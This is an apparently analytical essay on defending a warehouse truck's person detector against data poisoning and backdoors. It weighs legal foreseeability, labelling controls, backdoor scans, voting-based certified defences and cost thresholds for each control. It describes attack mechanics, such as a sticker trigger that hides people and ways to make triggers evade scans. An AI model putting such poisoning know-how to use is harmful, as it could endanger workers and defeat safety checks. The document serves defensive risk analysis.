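The Machinery Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It does not define a reasonably foreseeable attack, but one form of poisoning would meet the definition of misuse, because drivers in a hurry would predictably misuse a false-alarm button to make the next model brake less. The regulation also prohibits operators from changing a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the changes could create a hazard.

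It is harder to decide whether sabotage by a labeller or a supplier is reasonably foreseeable. The best argument against it is that "reasonably" has to exclude something. Someone could also weaken the truck's brakes on purpose, and engineers cannot analyse every imaginable act of sabotage. Nobody has publicly reported a poisoned certified component, most attackers have easier methods, and few people would gain anything from injuring a warehouse worker. Experiments show only that poisoning is possible, and if that were enough, every manufacturer would have to consider every published attack.

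However, an event can be foreseeable without being likely. The truck's maker can already name the people who could alter its data, the access they have and the changes they could make. It also knows of comparable cases, including the ByteDance intern, the SolarWinds update and the Triton attack on a safety system. Since the AI Act names data poisoning, a manufacturer would find it hard to claim after an accident that the threat was unforeseeable.

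The case for foreseeability is stronger, at least for deliberate damage to labels and tampering with a purchased model. It is weaker for a hidden backdoor meant to injure someone in an ordinary warehouse, because that would take access, planning and a motive that the maker has no particular reason to expect.

Another reason to read "foreseeable" broadly is that the next step takes little work. Under IEC 61508, the first step after finding an attack foreseeable is an analysis, which may show that existing checks are enough. A maker that wrongly treats poisoning as foreseeable might lose a few days of work, but if it wrongly rules poisoning out, nobody may ever check who can edit the labels.

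The answer also depends on where the truck will work. If the maker sold the same truck to an ammunition factory, which a state might want to attack, the maker would have to reconsider the threat of a hidden backdoor, even though the model and its training data had not changed.

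## How much integrity assurance the threat justifies

Most of what the warehouse truck's maker should spend on protecting its training data would be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked. Integrity assurance is the set of controls and evidence showing that data and weights are what the maker claims they are. Some controls, such as a second labeller for each image, catch honest mistakes as well as some kinds of sabotage. Others can be justified only by the attacks they might prevent, which may never happen.

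In the table, the first five controls help against accidents and attacks alike, and the last three mainly target attackers.

| Control | Accidents it helps with | Attacks it helps with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded origin of images and labels | Tracing a faulty batch | Tracing a dishonest source | Any error that nobody suspects yet |
| Access control | Files overwritten by mistake | Intruders, staff without permission | Authorised labellers and engineers |
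| Change logs | Unexplained edits | Edits to labels already accepted | Boxes that a labeller never drew |
| Double labelling | Oversights | A single dishonest labeller | Mistakes that both labellers make |
| Independent test data | Mistakes in the labelling instructions | Damage to groups that the test covers | A trigger that the test images lack |
| Backdoor scans | Some accidental triggers | Some planted triggers | Attacks unlike those the scan was built for |
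| Vetting of labellers | None | Applicants with a known history | Grievances that arise later |
| Training with guarantees | Errors confined to a few parts of the data | Sabotage confined to a few parts | A backdoored backbone, errors in every part |

### Controls that also catch honest mistakes

A record of origin shows who took each picture and who labelled it. It makes wrong labels cheaper to fix, though it doesn't reveal them. Suppose that relabelling costs 0.30 euros per image and the maker discovers that one labeller has been leaving people in the images unlabelled. Whether the labeller was careless or malicious, the record lets the maker relabel only that labeller's 2,000 images for 600 euros, instead of all 200,000 for 60,000 euros.

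Cinà and colleagues recommend access control, monitoring and audit trails against poisoning. They base this advice on established principles of computer security and do not measure how many attacks these controls prevent. A log would expose an engineer who deletes 50 boxes from finished labels. It would help less against a labeller who never draws the boxes, because there is no edit to record. Cryptographic signatures have the same limitation because they reveal only changes made after the maker has accepted the data.

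Cinà and colleagues also suggest collecting data at random times and places. This would make it harder for an accomplice with the helmet sticker to be in the warehouse on the day of a recording. The maker would also get pictures in more kinds of light, which helps the detector even if nobody attacks it.

Double labelling is more useful if the maker counts disagreements for each labeller. Suppose 100 labellers handle 2,000 images each, every image shows one person, and an honest labeller overlooks 3% of people. An honest labeller then makes about 60 omissions, with a standard deviation of about 8. A labeller who also leaves out 50 boxes on purpose has about 110 omissions, and stands out clearly if a second person labels every image.

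Checking only a tenth of the images is a much weaker test. An honest labeller would then have about 6 omissions in the check and the saboteur about 11, but roughly four of the 99 honest labellers would also reach 11 by chance. Real labellers also differ in skill, which makes a saboteur harder to identify.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, say that using several labellers is standard practice for getting better labels, but they give no figures on how often it exposes sabotage. The practice also misses mistakes that come from a bad instruction given to all the labellers.

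Independent test data can reveal such shared mistakes, provided the people who label it work from separate instructions. The best evidence comes from the KITTI driving images, where relabelling exposed a weakness that detectors had apparently learned from the original labels. Those labelling errors were accidental, but independent images would also expose an attack that makes a detector miss people crouching behind pallets, though not one triggered by the helmet sticker.

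### Controls aimed at attackers

A backdoor scan looks for signs of a planted trigger in a finished model. One well-known scan, which Cinà and colleagues describe, searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model switch its answer. A small patch may be enough in a backdoored model, while in a clean model almost the whole picture has to change. An attacker who expects this scan can make the trigger harder to find by adding correctly labelled pictures that contain it to the training data.

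Backdoor scans for object detectors are newer. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 288 detectors, a quarter of which were clean. One scan, ODSCAN, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, classified every detector as clean, so its accuracy was 50% in each comparison of 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors. ODSCAN was not designed for the attacks in this test, which disrupted detection across the whole image.

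The researchers' own scan, DistScan, checks a detector for a backdoor without searching for the trigger. It examines the many candidate detections that the detector produces before filtering out duplicates. In a clean detector, the mix of classes among these candidates resembles the mix in the training data. A backdoor shifts this mix even on pictures without the trigger, and DistScan flags the detector if the shift is too large.

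DistScan's average accuracy was 97%, but the researchers chose the alarm thresholds that worked best on the same detectors they were testing. In further tests with other attacks and detector designs, including attacks that make objects disappear, DistScan ranked a backdoored detector as more suspicious than a clean one 87% of the time, compared with 58% for ODSCAN and 50% for guessing. DistScan can also be sensitive to its settings. For one detector design, raising the minimum confidence for considering a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut DistScan's accuracy on everyday photographs from 95% to 68%.

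The truck's detector may have only one class, "person". If so, all its candidates belong to that class, so the mix of classes can't shift and DistScan has nothing to measure. The scan could work only if the detector also recognised other classes, such as pallets and trucks.

Even a good scan raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one detector in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scan catches 94% of these, as DistScan did on average, but also flags 1% of clean detectors. Out of 100,000 detectors, it would flag 94 with a backdoor and 999 without one. The maker would have to investigate about a dozen alarms for each real backdoor, and each investigation could delay a release.

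For image classifiers, the evidence is broader but no more encouraging. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. On the largest image dataset tested, only one defence, Metasift, both removed backdoors and kept the model accurate. On a smaller dataset, Metasift left models about 12% accurate, even without an attack.

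Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understated how well some of them work. A maker who doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor would also struggle to find better settings. For a safety component, the damage a defence does to clean models matters most, because lower accuracy makes the truck fail to detect more people in everyday operation.

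Filters that clean the data before training carry a similar danger. According to Cinà and colleagues, they remove samples that look very different from others with the same label, and an attacker can evade them with subtler changes, though these affect the model less. People crouching behind pallets also look unusual in the truck's data, so an automatic filter might delete the pictures the detector most needs. A person should therefore review what the filter flags.

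A backdoored backbone needs a different check. The maker could fine-tune a second detector from another vendor's backbone and compare the two on pictures from trucks in service. The detectors would disagree on a pattern that hides people from only one of them, but only after someone had worn it in front of a truck.

Gekker and colleagues include vetting among their priorities for companies that build the most capable AI systems. A background check can find a false identity or a criminal record, but it would probably have done little about the ByteDance intern, whose reported grievance arose at work. The maker can limit how much one person can alter without having to predict who will become angry.

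### Fifty models that vote

Some training methods guarantee that a small number of corrupted samples cannot change a model's answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Corrupting one part can change only one vote. If n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the result survives the corruption of any

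⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

parts, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that 50 models vote on whether a picture shows a person, and the result is 40 to 10. The formula gives 14.5, so the result survives the corruption of any 14 parts. In the worst case, all 14 affected models switch sides and the vote is still 26 to 24. A fifteenth would produce a tie.

This guarantee holds whether a saboteur, a careless labeller or a failing disk corrupted the 14 parts. But seven altered pictures may be enough to corrupt 14 parts. The method assigns each picture to a part based on its pixel values, so altering a picture can move it to another part and affect two models.

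Splitting the data among 50 models leaves each with little to train on. Each model would get only 4,000 of the truck's 200,000 images, and about eight of the 400 pictures of people crouching behind pallets. The vote might then be reliable for people standing in good light but poor for people who crouch.

Levine and Feizi measured this loss on traffic signs, using 39,209 training pictures. When they split the pictures into 50 parts and trained one model on each, the individual models were right 74% of the time and their combined vote was right 89% of the time. For half of the test pictures, the vote was right and guaranteed to stay the same if up to 20 training pictures were added or deleted. With 100 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee for half of the test pictures covered only four changes.

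The loss is much smaller if only the labels are in doubt. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures, and the method divides only the labels among the models. With the labels split into 400 parts, the vote on traffic signs was right 96% of the time, and half of the test pictures had a guarantee against up to 176 wrong labels. This method suits the threat from the truck's labeller, who can change labels but not pixels. But the truck's detector has to draw boxes rather than pick one answer per picture, and a guarantee for half of the pictures is too weak for a safety function.

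The guarantee also depends on how the maker divides the data. If the labeller deletes the boxes in 50 pictures and the method spreads these at random over 50 parts, they land in about 32 different parts. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive only 24 corrupted parts. The attack might still fail, because most of the affected models would see just one or two of the altered pictures, but the guarantee would no longer apply. If the maker kept each labeller's work within one part, the labeller could change only one vote, however many labels they falsified.

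This scheme does not help if all 50 models start from the same backdoored backbone or all the labellers follow the same bad instruction. For a more cautious vote, the maker could have the truck brake whenever at least 10 of the 50 models report a person. To hide someone whom 40 models would normally detect, an attacker would then have to corrupt 31 of them. But the truck would also stop more often for no reason, which would give its users a motive to tamper with it.

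In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured how much computing time these defenses take, using smaller networks as the number of models grew. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But the 16 models took six to eight times as long to process the test images, which is a serious drawback on a truck that has to brake in time.

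As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi also suggest estimating how many models the data can support by dividing the size of the data set by the number of samples needed to learn the task. If a model needs 80 pictures to learn to recognise crouching people, the truck's 400 pictures are enough for five models. If all five agree, corrupting two parts of the data can't change the result of the vote. They add that the guarantee covers a backdoor only if its trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data, so it doesn't cover triggers that arise by accident.

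Better methods may not remove the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train more than one model. But if its unproven conjecture holds, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. A constant factor can be large, so there may be room for improvement.

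### Whether the maker needs a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can manage attacks on machine learning without robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot easily subvert. They compare costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are under attack. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none against the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

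z = A · p

If an ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of predictions are under attack, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The cost of training the robust model makes it even harder to justify.

They developed this comparison for evasion but also apply it to poisoning, whose probability they judge, without measuring it, to be close to zero. They reason that companies have cheaper defences, such as signing each picture together with its label, using several labellers, and going back to older data after an attack. They also argue that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. This last argument looks weaker given how few altered samples the backdoors in lane detectors and language models needed.

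Raff and colleagues acknowledge that signing does not stop someone who alters a picture before it is labelled or who gets a job as a labeller. How much this matters depends on what else protects people from the truck.

Suppose first that the truck also has a laser scanner, which contains no trained model and stops the truck when anything comes too close. If the scanner fails in one of 1,000 encounters (an invented figure), the truck still stops in the other 999, even if the helmet sticker always hides the person from the detector. The argument of Raff and colleagues holds comfortably in this case. The scanner works regardless of which trigger the attacker chose, and it also protects people the detector misses by accident. But it has blind spots, and a scanner aimed along the floor may miss someone leaning into the aisle from a shelf.

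If the detector is the only protection, the truck never stops for a person with the sticker. The maker can then do without a robust model only if attacks are very rare, and the public record is too short to confirm that they are.

But a robust model could still be the wrong choice. Suppose the ordinary detector finds 98% of people and the robust one 97%. By the formula, the robust detector breaks even when p is 0.01/0.98, so if fewer than about one encounter in 100 involved an attack, its extra misses would hurt more people than it saved. The truck's maker would do better to add a scanner. If that isn't possible, for example because the truck has to drive up to goods but stop for people, the maker has a stronger reason to pay for double labelling and independent test data.

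Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks, and for successful companies whose models end up in their customers' products. They call a hacker poisoning models in such a supply chain a realistic threat. The truck's backbone vendor could be among these exceptions, and so could the truck's maker if it sold to a government ammunition factory.

### When a control pays for itself

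The maker can work out how likely an attack would have to be for a control to be worth its cost. Let C be the cost of the control per release, B the accidental loss it prevents, L the loss from a successful attack, and r the fraction by which the control reduces the chance of that loss. The control pays if the chance q of the loss, without the control, is greater than

(C − B) / (r · L)

The figures in this example are invented. Labelling the 200,000 images a second time costs 60,000 euros and halves the chance of a 20-million-euro loss, which includes compensation, a recall and cancelled orders. If the second labelling prevents no accidents, it pays for itself when the chance of that loss without it exceeds 60,000/(0.5 × 20,000,000), or 0.6% per release.

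Suppose attempts on the truck happen between once in 1,000 years and once in ten years, and one attempt in ten causes the loss. With two releases a year, q is then between 0.005% and 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, preventing attacks would not by itself cover the cost of double labelling.

If the second round of labelling also prevents 30,000 euros of accidental loss per release, for example by avoiding a failed release test, the threshold falls to 0.3%. If it prevents 60,000 euros, it covers its cost even if there is no attacker.

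A control that works only against attackers has to be justified by the risk of attack alone. A backdoor scan that costs 10,000 euros and reduces the chance of the loss by 5% is worth the money only if q exceeds 1%, even though it costs a sixth as much as double labelling.

After the first release, the maker needs second labels only for new images. For 20,000 such images, the cost would drop to 6,000 euros and the threshold to 0.06%, provided that the control still halves the risk.

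### Why safety law doesn't stop at break-even

In Britain, employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in 1949, in the case of a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. Under that ruling, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the law can require a precaution even when it costs slightly more than the injuries it would prevent.

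The law sets no fixed weight, but British regulatory practice has used factors of up to 10. Suppose that 2 million of the 20 million euros is harm to people and the rest is the maker's commercial loss. With a factor of 10, the harm counts as 20 million and the total as 38 million. The threshold for double labelling then falls from 0.6% to about 0.3%, even if double labelling prevents no accidents. A maker who thought attempts might happen once in ten years would have to pay for it.

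The weighting doesn't make every precaution compulsory. If q is only 0.005%, double labelling costs more than 60 times its weighted benefit of about 950 euros. That would count as grossly disproportionate if accidents gave no further reason to do it.

British regulators also expect companies to follow recognised good practice first, and do not accept a cost calculation as a reason for doing less. An assessor who regards double labelling as good practice might therefore ask for it even if a cost calculation does not justify it. For a truck sold in the European Union, the Machinery Regulation requires adequate protection of critical data and sets no cost limit on this duty.

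A break-even calculation is more useful for choosing between controls than for justifying having no controls. It favours controls that also reduce accidents, and it shows which controls against attacks alone would be worth their cost only if an attack were implausibly likely.

### Effort by attacker and access path

The table applies this reasoning to the truck. The third column lists the integrity assurance justified in an ordinary warehouse where the truck also has an independent protective device. The last column lists the additional assurance justified if the detector is the only protection or the site is an attractive target.

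Measures against one attacker often cover others. A competitor, for example, acts through one of the other attackers in the table, so no separate controls are needed against it. States are the main exception. Gekker and colleagues write that the threat states pose to leading AI companies is more than any one company can deal with alone, and a maker of warehouse trucks is likely to have far fewer resources than those companies. For a sensitive site, it is sensible to limit what a poisoned detector can do and to ask the customer or its government for help.

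| Attacker | Access path | Justified in an ordinary warehouse | Added for a sole protection or an attractive target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the truck's maker | Edits data, training code or the release | Logs of every label edit; different people responsible for training and test data | A second person approves every change to labels and weights |
| Labelling supplier's staff | Draws the boxes | Random allocation of images; double labelling as far as accidents justify it; error counts for each labeller | Double labelling of every image |
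| Labelling company | Labels half of the images | Another company labels the test images | The other supplier relabels a large sample |
| Backbone vendor | Delivers the starting weights | Recorded version and signature | A comparison with a detector built on another backbone; a backdoor scan that suits the detector |
| Outside criminal | Steals an account | Ordinary network security; an offline copy of the data | Regular comparison of the data with that copy |
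| Competitor | Bribes or hires someone listed above | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| State | Combines several routes | Nothing extra | An independent protective device where possible; vetted staff; government help |
| User | Sends pictures or false-alarm reports | A person reviews reports before training | A limit on each customer's share of the data |
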